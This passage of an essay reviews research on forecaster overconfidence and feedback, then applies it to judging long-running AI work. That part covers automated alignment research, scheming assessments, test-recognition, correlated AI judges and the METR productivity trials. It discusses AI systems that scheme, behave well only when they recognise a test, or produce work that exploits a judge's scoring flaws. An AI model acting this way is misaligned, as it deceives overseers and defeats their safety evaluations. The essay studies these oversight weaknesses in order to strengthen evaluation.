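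Mandel and Barnes put more weight on accountability. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials, and a confident forecast that turns out wrong is embarrassing. This would explain why analysts were more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers (a median of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 on less important questions). But the National Intelligence Estimates of the 1950s were also important, and they were overconfident. Perhaps analysts have reason to overstate a danger when they fear missing it, as with a new nuclear power, and to stay closer to 50% when they fear being confidently wrong.

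The Canadian analysts may also have had easier questions. As Mandel wrote in Policy Options (2014), "It is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time." Someone who is 75% sure of every answer will look underconfident on easy questions, where 94% of their answers are right, and overconfident on hard ones, where 57% are.

Mandel and Barnes doubt that easy questions are the main reason for the analysts' underconfidence. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, but the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that experts classed as harder (a median of 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the easier ones). In the follow-up, the analysts also did as well on the reports' key judgments as on the rest. However, "harder" here means harder than the unit's other forecasts, and the analysts were still very good at telling which of these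 events would happen. Stastny and Lehner thought that their questions were unusually challenging.

Easier questions probably account for much of the gap between the Canadian analysts and the surveyed officials, while accountability better explains why the Canadians were most cautious when the stakes were highest. Poor feedback still matters, because Canadian analysts who had seen their scores could have learned to be bolder, just as the officials learned to be more careful. Poor feedback can preserve excessive caution as easily as excessive confidence, so it may not be possible to predict the direction of a bias from how hard the outcomes are to verify.

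### Experts and distant events

None of these studies compares the same people's forecasts over very different periods. Tetlock made that comparison in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a long-running project in which most forecasts looked between one and five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues' summary of the results says that accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Experts struggled to do better than people from other fields. They were also overconfident. However, the fall in accuracy does not show that their overconfidence grew, because forecasters can remain well calibrated by becoming less certain about more distant events.

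In the forecasts for up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, where accuracy also fell faster. The comparison depends on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been greater if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

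Good calibration at long range can also result from two mistakes that cancel out. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up over time. Suppose a country has a 7% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, which makes the chance over 25 years about 30% (1 − 0.93⁵). An expert who is too worried about the country gives a 20% chance for the first five years. At that rate, the chance over 25 years would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). But the expert hardly adjusts for the longer period and says 30%, which happens to be correct. The bias seems to vanish over the longer period, although the expert has misjudged both the danger and how it accumulates.

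## Is missing feedback the cause, or only a hard task?

Doctors are far more overconfident than weather forecasters, and they get worse feedback. But they have less practice at stating probabilities and more reason to err on the side of treating, so comparing professions can't show that poor feedback causes bias. Experimenters can test this more directly by giving everyone the same task and changing only the feedback, the clarity of the evidence or the difficulty.

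### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The main rival explanation is that some tasks are harder. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, gave 150 students twenty trivia questions each. Each student's questions were all hard, all medium or all easy.

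| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28.5% | 21.0% | +7.5 points |
| Medium | 48.0% | 57.5% | −9.5 points |
| Easy | 67.6% | 79.0% | −11.4 points |

The effect can persist even when feedback is prompt and complete. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes. The students estimated their score on each quiz before seeing the answers, and learned the true score before starting the next one. On hard quizzes they got 0.7 questions right on average but thought they had got 1.5. On easy ones they got 8.9 right and thought they had got 8.6. The overestimate on hard quizzes fell from 1.15 questions in the first round to 0.63 in the last, but the researchers found no steady improvement distinguishable from chance.

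In Moore and Healy's explanation, people can misjudge their scores even when they reason well. A student might expect to get about five questions right, then find the quiz baffling. Unsure which guesses were lucky, the student should estimate a score between five and the score suggested by how hard the quiz felt. Estimates made this way will be too high if the quiz was hard and too low if it was easy. Feedback on the last quiz doesn't help much, because the student still doesn't know how hard the next one will be. In four experiments by Grieco and Hogarth, this explanation correctly predicted how people estimated their own scores, but not how they compared themselves with others.

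If the explanation is right, difficulty causes a bias mainly when people don't expect it, so a strategist who knows from experience that strategy is hard need not be overconfident about it. Across Moore and Healy's three levels of difficulty, the errors nearly cancelled out, leaving an average overestimate of about 0.2 questions. Pulford and Colman's students, who got hard questions every time, seem to have adapted. They were 13 to 18 points overconfident on the first ten questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the last ten.

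Moore and Healy also found overconfidence that did not depend on difficulty. They asked students how likely each possible quiz score was, and used the answers to work out the range that each student was about 90% sure of. The true score fell inside that range only 73% of the time. Students were too sure on easy, medium and hard quizzes, and in every round, even though they earned more for accurate estimates and always learned the results.

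### How luck can look like overconfidence

Part of the hard–easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) give the example of a student who takes four 20-question quizzes, has a 75% chance of getting each question right, and always reports 75% confidence. The student has no bias and the quizzes are equally difficult, but luck affects the scores.

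| Quiz | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| 4 | 75% | 70% | +5 points |

A researcher who sorts the quizzes by score will conclude that the student was overconfident on the two hard ones and underconfident on the two easy ones. The mistake comes from using the same score to judge a quiz's difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. One remedy is to measure difficulty with half of each quiz's questions and overconfidence with the other half, so that luck in one half doesn't affect the other.

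Merkle proved in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009) that almost any realistic set of tests will produce a hard–easy effect, both in judges whose stated probabilities are all exactly right and in judges who answer at random. Finding the effect therefore doesn't show how good a judge is.

The ends of the scale create a similar illusion. When a question has two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Suppose people sometimes misstate their confidence by ten points. Someone who is guessing can only err upwards, to 60%, and will look overconfident, while someone who is certain and right can only err downwards, to 90%, and will look underconfident. Juslin and colleagues estimated that such errors would produce about six points of overconfidence on questions people get right half the time, and about six points of underconfidence on questions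 they always get right.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so rules of thumb that usually work often fail on their questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of hand-picked questions with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% for both, but people got 64% of the hand-picked questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were therefore overconfident by nine points on the hand-picked questions and one point on the random ones. Difficulty alone does not explain this gap, because among sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was ten points for hand-picked questions and five for random ones.

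Juslin and colleagues corrected the random sets from their own laboratory for luck and for the ends of the scale. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in correct answers. Afterwards it fell by only 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

These results cover only general-knowledge questions with two answers, so they don't rule out the effect in other settings. Pulford and Colman sorted their questions in advance using a separate group of students, so luck in the main experiment can't explain their results, though the ends of the scale might contribute. Harvey (1997) reviewed the debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions. Still, a study that finds more overconfidence on harder questions has probably exaggerated the difference unless it corrected for these problems.

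### Results or a track record

If missing feedback causes bias, supplying it should reduce the bias. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran one of the largest tests of this, with 443 people. Participants saw a grid of letters for half a second, said whether it held more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after each of the 330 grids whether they had been right.

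Feedback did not make people better at telling the grids apart, but it reduced their average bias towards one letter by about 15%. This difference was just statistically significant on one test and just short of significance on a less powerful one. Confidence also became more realistic, since people who were better at the task tended to be more confident only when they received feedback. Neither improvement carried over when the same people judged whether a grid held more red or blue circles. Because some people favoured X and others O, their biases would largely have cancelled out across a group, unlike optimism shared by a whole profession.

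Forecasting experiments have found less benefit from outcomes alone. Fischer (1982), in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*, had people predict the grades of 40 first-year students. Telling them the true grade after each prediction had no effect. Pulford and Colman read half their students the correct answer after every question, which made no significant difference either. Their test was weak, though, because people can usually tell when they don't know a trivia answer. The students who heard the answers only at the end also became less overconfident as they worked through the hard questions.

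Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared the effect of showing people outcomes with that of showing them a summary of their calibration. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Seeing the outcomes had very little effect, but people who saw how often their 70% or 90% forecasts had come true became better calibrated and less likely to give events too high a probability. The improvement came all at once, between the second and third sessions.

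The summary may work better because it makes the bias easier to see. If a forecaster says "90%" when 70% would be right, about six of twenty such forecasts will fail instead of the expected two. The difference is easy to see in a table but hard to notice when the failures arrive one by one, mixed in with forecasts of 60% and 75% that were also expected to fail sometimes. The forecaster has then received all the necessary feedback but never learned of the bias. The two-minute warning that made national security officials more cautious also gave them a summary, though of other people's mistakes.

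Summaries of past performance don't always reduce overconfidence. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod in which people who received detailed statistics on their performance in a similar test a week earlier did not become significantly less overconfident. But Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that the calibration of stock-price forecasts improved with every kind of feedback they tried, including outcomes alone. Their study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

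The type of feedback also matters. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that people given feedback on their performance became less overconfident, while people given information about the subject they were judging became more overconfident. Learning more about a subject may increase people's confidence faster than their accuracy, as it did for Oskamp's psychologists when they read more of a case history.

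There is also some evidence that overconfidence can grow when feedback is missing. In an experiment by Paese and Sniezek that Pulford and Colman describe, people predicted baseball players' performance without ever learning the results. Their confidence rose with practice, but their accuracy did not. They apparently assumed that practice had made them better.

### Does waiting make people more biased?

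Delay has much less experimental support. In the experiment with AI agents described earlier, people who saw results late had trouble working out which decision had caused a failure. But this was because they had made several decisions in the meantime, so the problem was ambiguity as much as delay.

Delayed feedback can even help people learn. *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences* reports two experiments in an engineering course. Students received feedback on their weekly homework either straight after the deadline or a week later, and those who waited did better on new problems in later exams. The experiments measured knowledge rather than bias, and students received clear feedback before the exam. Students who waited a week also had as many results to learn from by the end of term as those who didn't, whereas a strategist who waits ten years for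 each result has hardly any.

Delays may do more harm when people have to act in the meantime. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* describes a simulated market in which people managed a new product. The experimenters varied how strongly the market reacted to the players' decisions, through the kinds of feedback loops and delays that produce booms and busts. Players did much worse when these reactions were complex, and the gap remained after repeated play. But the experiment measured how well players did, not the direction of their errors, and it did not separate the effect of delay from the effects of the other complications.

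### Mixed qualifications and smudged fingerprints

The theory of elastic justification predicts that unclear evidence gives people more room to reach the conclusion they prefer. Hiring experiments can test this by keeping the job the same and varying the candidate's race and qualifications.

Dovidio and Gaertner (2000), in *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, asked white American students to assess a black or white candidate for peer counsellor. When the qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, students treated black and white candidates about equally. When the qualifications were mixed, they recommended roughly three-quarters of the white candidates but fewer than half of the black ones. Students tested ten years after the first group, which took part in 1988–89, expressed less prejudice but showed the same pattern.

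Other research on hiring supports this only in part. *A Meta-Analysis of Gender Stereotypes and Bias in Experimental Simulations of Employment Decision Making* (Koch, D'Mello and Sackett, 2015) combined 136 results from simulated employment decisions. Evaluators preferred men for jobs that mostly men do. Giving them more information did not consistently reduce this bias, but clear evidence that a candidate was highly competent did. This suggests that people need clear evidence, which more information may not provide.

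For a field experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented résumés. Applicants with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically black names, and the gap was wider for the better résumés. If employers discriminated only in doubtful cases, the gap should have been narrower for those résumés. However, a better-than-average résumé may still leave an employer unsure whether to interview the applicant, especially if the employer only skims it.

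Fingerprint comparison allows a similar test, because experimenters can choose prints that clearly differ or prints that are hard to tell apart. In *When Emotions Get the Better of Us*, Dror, Péron and colleagues (2005) had 27 people without forensic training judge whether pairs of prints matched. Disturbing crime photographs and stories made them more likely to report a match when the prints were ambiguous, but not when the prints clearly differed.

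Whether trained examiners behave the same way is less certain. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners prints they had judged in earlier cases, some with new information suggesting the opposite conclusion. Four of the six contradicted at least one of their earlier decisions. But in *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?* (2008), Hall and Player asked 70 examiners to assess a poor-quality print, telling some that it came from a murder and others that it came from a forgery. The story made no significant difference to their conclusions, although many felt it had affected them. A print from a murder scene may be upsetting without giving an examiner any reason to expect a match, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of stronger hints, such as a suspect's confession.

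### When noisy evidence reverses the error

In the hiring and fingerprint experiments, ambiguity let people lean towards an answer they already favoured. Noisy evidence can also change how strongly people react to news, even when they have no preferred answer.

In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, a University of Pennsylvania working paper, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) try to explain why people usually react too little to new information in laboratories and too much in financial markets. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price on a given day, and a bad one has a 30% chance. If the price rises today, the chance that the asset is good goes from 50% to 70%, but most people raise their estimate by less.

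Suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five types, which have a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of rising in price. After one rise, the chance that it is the best type should go from 20% to only 28%, and the chance of another rise from 50% to 54%. But a rise makes people think of the best type. Someone who gives that type a 50% chance, and divides the rest correctly among the other four, will put the chance of another rise at 59%, so their estimate will go up by more than twice as much as it should.

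Ba and colleagues propose that people overreact to news because they focus on the possibility that best fits it, and underreact because they process the numbers imprecisely. They argue that imprecision dominates in simple settings and the narrow focus dominates in complex ones. To test this, they showed people a coloured ball drawn from one of several bags whose contents were known, and asked how likely it was to have come from each bag. With two bags that were equally likely at the start, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted, and overreaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to eleven. People also overreacted more when the colour said less about which bag the ball came from, and when it pointed to a bag that had seemed unlikely.

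Difficulty can produce both errors within a single task. *Coarse Categories in a Complex World* (Graeber, Roth and Sammon, 2025) studied how investors respond to companies' earnings announcements. An announcement includes a number, such as earnings of $1.80 a share, and a simple category, such as beating the analysts' forecast of $1.65. In an experiment, investors predicted how share prices would react, and a random half of them had irrelevant extra information and a 40-second time limit. These investors reacted more strongly to whether a company had narrowly beaten or missed the forecast, and less to how large the difference was. The same pattern appeared in more than 176,000 real announcements and was stronger for companies that were hard to value.

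Overreaction does not always add to a bias, since the errors after good and bad news may cancel out. It can even reduce an existing bias while adding noise. For example, with noisy feedback (s = 30), the engineer who believed that bridges take 90 weeks when they really take 100 should give the figure from one bridge a weight of about 3%, which leaves a bias of 9.7 weeks. A weight of 30% would leave a bias of only 7 weeks, but luck on that bridge would shift the estimate by about 9 weeks in either direction, instead of less than one.

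### How strong is the causal evidence?

Experiments that randomly assigned people to hard or easy questions show that difficulty has a large effect on how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. But part of the usual hard–easy effect is an artefact, and the rest seems to depend on whether people expect the difficulty. Difficulty also makes people overreact to some news and underreact to other news, so it poorly predicts the direction of a bias.

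The evidence that feedback reduces overconfidence is moderately strong when people see how often they were right at each level of confidence. It is weaker when they learn only individual outcomes, and what they learn from feedback on one task may not help them with the next. Doctors might therefore remain overconfident even if they learned every patient's final diagnosis, unless someone also compared those diagnoses with the probabilities the doctors had given.

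Moderate evidence suggests that ambiguity causes bias in people who already lean towards an answer. The clearest evidence comes from students judging job candidates and untrained people comparing fingerprints, while results for employers and forensic experts are mixed. The evidence that delay causes bias is the weakest. No experiment described here changed only the waiting time and measured the effect on bias, and delays of about a week seem to do little harm.

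## What does this predict for judging superhuman or long-running AI work?

AI systems now work on single tasks for days and do some of them better than any human expert. Like many of the doctors, analysts and strategists described so far, the people who judge this work may get clear results late or never, so they may make similar mistakes.

The most developed version of this argument concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation helping to check that the next is safe. The plan produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis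 and colleagues argue that this assessment could look convincing and be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

### Judging safety without an answer key

Some alignment work is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. Other work has no clear standard of success, but people can sometimes judge such tasks reliably. For example, they seldom get wrong whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

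One of these tasks is interpreting safety tests. Developers can't find out whether a system is dangerous by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Instead, they test its honesty in staged situations or look for warning signs in its internal workings, and then must judge how well the results predict its behaviour in the real world. Another task is combining many such results into a single probability when they may share the same errors.

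Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that experts can misjudge such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics corrected the mistake because its hypotheses are easy to test, while fields such as psychology, where testing is harder, have been slower to correct theirs. The example shows that a whole field can share an error, but not that alignment researchers lean towards optimism.

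Optimistic mistakes are more dangerous, though, because people may discover them only when the deployed system causes harm. An overly pessimistic assessment delays release, which leaves time for more tests. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients. Testing it on patients is much more informative, but they may die before anyone learns that the drug has failed.

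Griffin argues that people who try to make AI more capable face an easier trade-off. It may be hard to tell whether a research idea is good, but they can eventually see whether it raises scores on standard tests. For alignment, the most direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence. Even a release that goes well would give ambiguous feedback, since the system may be safe or may not have had an opportunity to do harm.

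### Work selected to please the judge

AI developers often train systems to produce work that judges rate highly, or generate many answers and keep the one with the best score. A patient's symptoms aren't designed to impress the doctor. Consultants and analysts do have reasons to please their audience, but they can't try out thousands of versions on it first.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 research reports whose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge with no bias but some normally distributed random error scores each report and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner will look like this.

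| Standard deviation of the judge's error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the scores have a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from quality and 4 from error. The best of 100 scores lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and 2.51 × √5 = 5.6. Only a fifth of that is quality, and the rest is luck. For an error with standard deviation σ, a formula given by Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reduces in this case to

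overrating = 2.51 × σ² ÷ √(1 + σ²)

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. Choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options that the judge has overrated by chance, which turns random error into bias.

Suppose the developer requires a score of 3 before anyone may rely on a report. The typical winner in the last row passes easily, while the typical winner with an error of 0.5 narrowly fails, even though the failing report's true quality is twice as high. Generating more reports widens the gap between score and quality. With an error of 2, going from 100 reports to 1,000 raises the winner's true quality from 1.1 to 1.4, but raises the overrating from 4.5 to 5.8. Picking the top-scoring report is still better than picking one at random, which would give an average quality of zero, but treating the winner's score as its true quality does harm.

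*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in AI models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best. With only 16 questions to score each version, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on separate questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 questions. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about six points.

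Fresh questions solved the problem because each had a known answer. When no answer is available, a second judge may repeat the mistake that led the first to pick the winner. For example, if every judge gives two extra points to reports with a confident summary, a new judge will too. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which a model used to choose between treatments is accurate and calibrated on past data but slightly wrong in form. The treatment it picks looks about as good as the best one available but has no benefit, and using separate data for choosing and checking doesn't prevent this.

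Training can also change which mistakes remain. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 of them. Training against the kinds of errors they catch cuts those from 90 to 9 but leaves the other 10. The work now has 19 errors instead of 100. But reviewers who still believe, from experience, that they catch nine errors in ten will find 9 and conclude that they missed 1, when they missed 10.

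Bowkis and colleagues expect this concentration of hidden errors in AI research, and give further reasons why reviewers may miss them. An agent may make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the system that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

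*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation gets more expensive as tasks take more steps, and that developers can use other AI models as judges instead. But feedback that depends less on independent evidence is more vulnerable to shared errors and to systems that exploit flaws in the scoring.

### Why ten studies may be worth only two

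More research may not make up for unreliable judges if the studies have related errors. When each study has its own random error, ten of them give a much better answer than one. But Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose each study's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.5. Half of each study's error variance then comes from something they all share, and half is its own. Averaging ten studies reduces their separate errors to a variance of 0.05 but leaves the shared part at 0.5, so the average has an error variance of 0.55. Since 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8, the ten studies carry the information of about 1.8 independent ones. In general, k studies with a correlation of ρ are worth

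k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred studies are worth 1.98, and no number of them can be worth more than two.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper alone would double the odds that the system is safe. Ten independent papers would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a 0.1% chance of scheming. If the ten papers are worth only 1.8 independent ones, the odds rise to about 3.5 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 22%. Treating the papers as independent would therefore greatly understate the risk, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct.

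Correcting for this requires knowing the correlation, but researchers may not know which assumptions their work shares. Past data can also mislead them. A reader's comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the argument, compares the problem to the pricing of complex loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from a period when house prices only rose, so their models failed when prices fell.

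Panels of judges have the same problem. Adding judges with similar biases makes the verdict much steadier without bringing it much closer to the truth. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce those biases only as much as 1.1 independent judges would, while the noise in their average falls to 29% of a single judge's.

AI judges seem to share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. By a rougher estimate, ten people's votes on the same kinds of questions were worth four to six independent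 ones. Kohli scored the models against the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of their "errors" may have been reasonable readings of unclear sentences. But the models also shared errors on a test with fixed answers.

A larger panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 AI judges of online shopping data were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge in it, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member.

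### Predictions that could fail

If AI work follows the pattern proposed for human professions, and if selection adds to the bias, the following should be true.

| Prediction | How to test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overrate AI work more as tasks get longer and harder to check | Have the same judges score short and long tasks that have known answers | Overrating stays level or falls |
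| The error follows the judge's hopes | Randomly give judges a reason to want the work to pass or to fail | Both groups give the same scores |
| The bias survives experience | Compare beginners with veterans who never learned the true results | Veterans are much less biased |
| Agreement between judges does not reveal the bias | Compare how often judges agree with how often they are right | Unanimous verdicts are as reliable on hard-to-check work as on easy work |

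The first test could easily give a misleading result. AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, and people tend to be overconfident about hard questions even when they get quick feedback. Suppose judges approve 70% of short tasks and 70% of long ones. If 70% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones actually succeed, overrating rises from zero to 50 percentage points, even if both are equally easy to check. A fairer test would compare tasks with the same success rate, or give half the judges a reliable way to check the answer.

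Judges can also hope for opposite results. A developer's staff may want a system to pass, while a competitor or a critic of the company may want it to fail. Averaging their scores could hide both biases, so researchers should measure each group's error separately.

Evidence from intelligence analysis suggests that poor feedback alone doesn't determine the direction of a bias. The direction is easier to predict when developers keep the work that judges rate highest. The scores of that work should be too high, even if the judges are neutral or severe on average. For example, a judge who takes one point off every report would still overrate the winner in the last row of the table by 3.5 points.

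All these tests need a known correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or research questions that scientists settled after the AI system's training data ends. Such tests can't include work that nobody knows how to judge, so conclusions about the hardest tasks would always depend on extrapolation.

### Why feedback on AI could be better

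A developer can run an AI agent on the same task a hundred times, change one detail, keep a complete log and add problems whose answers are already known. A hospital can't treat the same coma patient twice, and a government can't rerun a crisis to see whether its warning was necessary. By the learning formula, 180 noisy outcomes can remove most of a bias that would largely remain after 20. An AI evaluator might see 180 outcomes in a day, while few strategists will ever see that many.

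In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic measures progress with automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke bad behaviour in the model and another judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. A model may also behave well only when it recognises a test, though Leike thinks this has played a fairly minor role. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 recognise tests more often, and removed it. The final model recognised them much less and also behaved much better. AI developers can change one suspected cause and test again in this way, which doctors can rarely do with the same patient.

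Leike also argues that people can avoid having to judge a superintelligence directly by building an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, and letting it help with the harder problem. If they doubt an important result, they can ask AI systems to replicate it many times.

Replication works well against random errors, but if the same model or closely related ones repeat the study, they may also repeat its mistakes. A reader makes this objection in a comment on Leike's essay, adding that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Leike concedes that Anthropic has made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, and that current methods will work less well once people can't understand what the models are doing.

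Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests dividing the work by how well people can evaluate it. Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research is harder to judge, because often people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for judging the rest. Evaluators can also look at how the AI system produced its work. However, they often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest research, and they may not have that reassurance with an AI system.

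Judges may also learn to distrust AI work. Another comment on the LessWrong summary predicts that people will know some AI research is bad without knowing which, and will give all of it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with millions of AI papers changing people's minds no more than thousands of human ones would. The selection example partly supports this, because a judge who knows that only a fifth of the variation in scores comes from quality can divide the winning score of 5.6 by five and get 1.1, which is correct on average. But finding that fraction takes reports of known quality.

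Tests with planted errors could supply that figure if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If a test contained only errors of the kind reviewers already catch, the reviewers who missed ten errors instead of one would score well and keep their false belief.

The advantages of AI are therefore greatest for short tasks that someone understands well. Developers can run a hundred copies of a month-long task at once, but they still have to wait a month and pay for every copy. If the task is to plan a company's next ten years, rerunning the agent a hundred times produces a hundred plans but doesn't show how any of them would turn out. To plant a realistic error in superhuman work, a person or another AI system has to understand the work well enough to know what a subtle mistake would look like.

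## What has happened when people and models judged hard-to-check AI work?

A programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured that difference for 16 experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The AI tools in their trial are long out of date, but the trial still clearly shows how badly people can misjudge what AI does for them.

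### Slower work that felt faster

The developers worked on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
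| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even if the true figure was 2%, the developers' final estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable to AI. By then they had each done an average of eight or nine tasks with AI, which had moved their estimate by only four points.

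Finishing a task taught the developers little about how AI affected their speed, because they did each task only once. One task was to fix a bug in a program that splits text into sentences. The developer expected it to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was randomly assigned to work without AI, and finished in 24 minutes. If the developer had used AI and it had slowed the work by 19%, the fix would have taken about 29 minutes. Because that is about half the expected hour, the developer might well have credited AI, when the task was just easier than it looked.

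A developer who kept careful records could have compared task times with and without AI, but each developer had only about 15 tasks. If task times average two hours with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the difference between eight tasks with AI and seven without has a standard error of about 47 minutes. A 19% slowdown would be only 23 minutes. For the slowdown to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 125 tasks of each kind, a total of roughly as many as all 16 developers did together.

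The developers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. Some told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. That can't explain the forecasts of the economists and machine-learning experts, who did none of the tasks. Becker and colleagues had offered to pay these forecasters for accuracy.

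Becker and colleagues warn against concluding from this slowdown that AI slows down programmers in general. They think AI had less room to help in their study because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large.

### After the tools improved

Newer AI tools probably do save time. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR believes that AI now speeds developers up, probably by more than these figures, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

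Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them but make no difference to the other six. AI would then save four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer holds back those four tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

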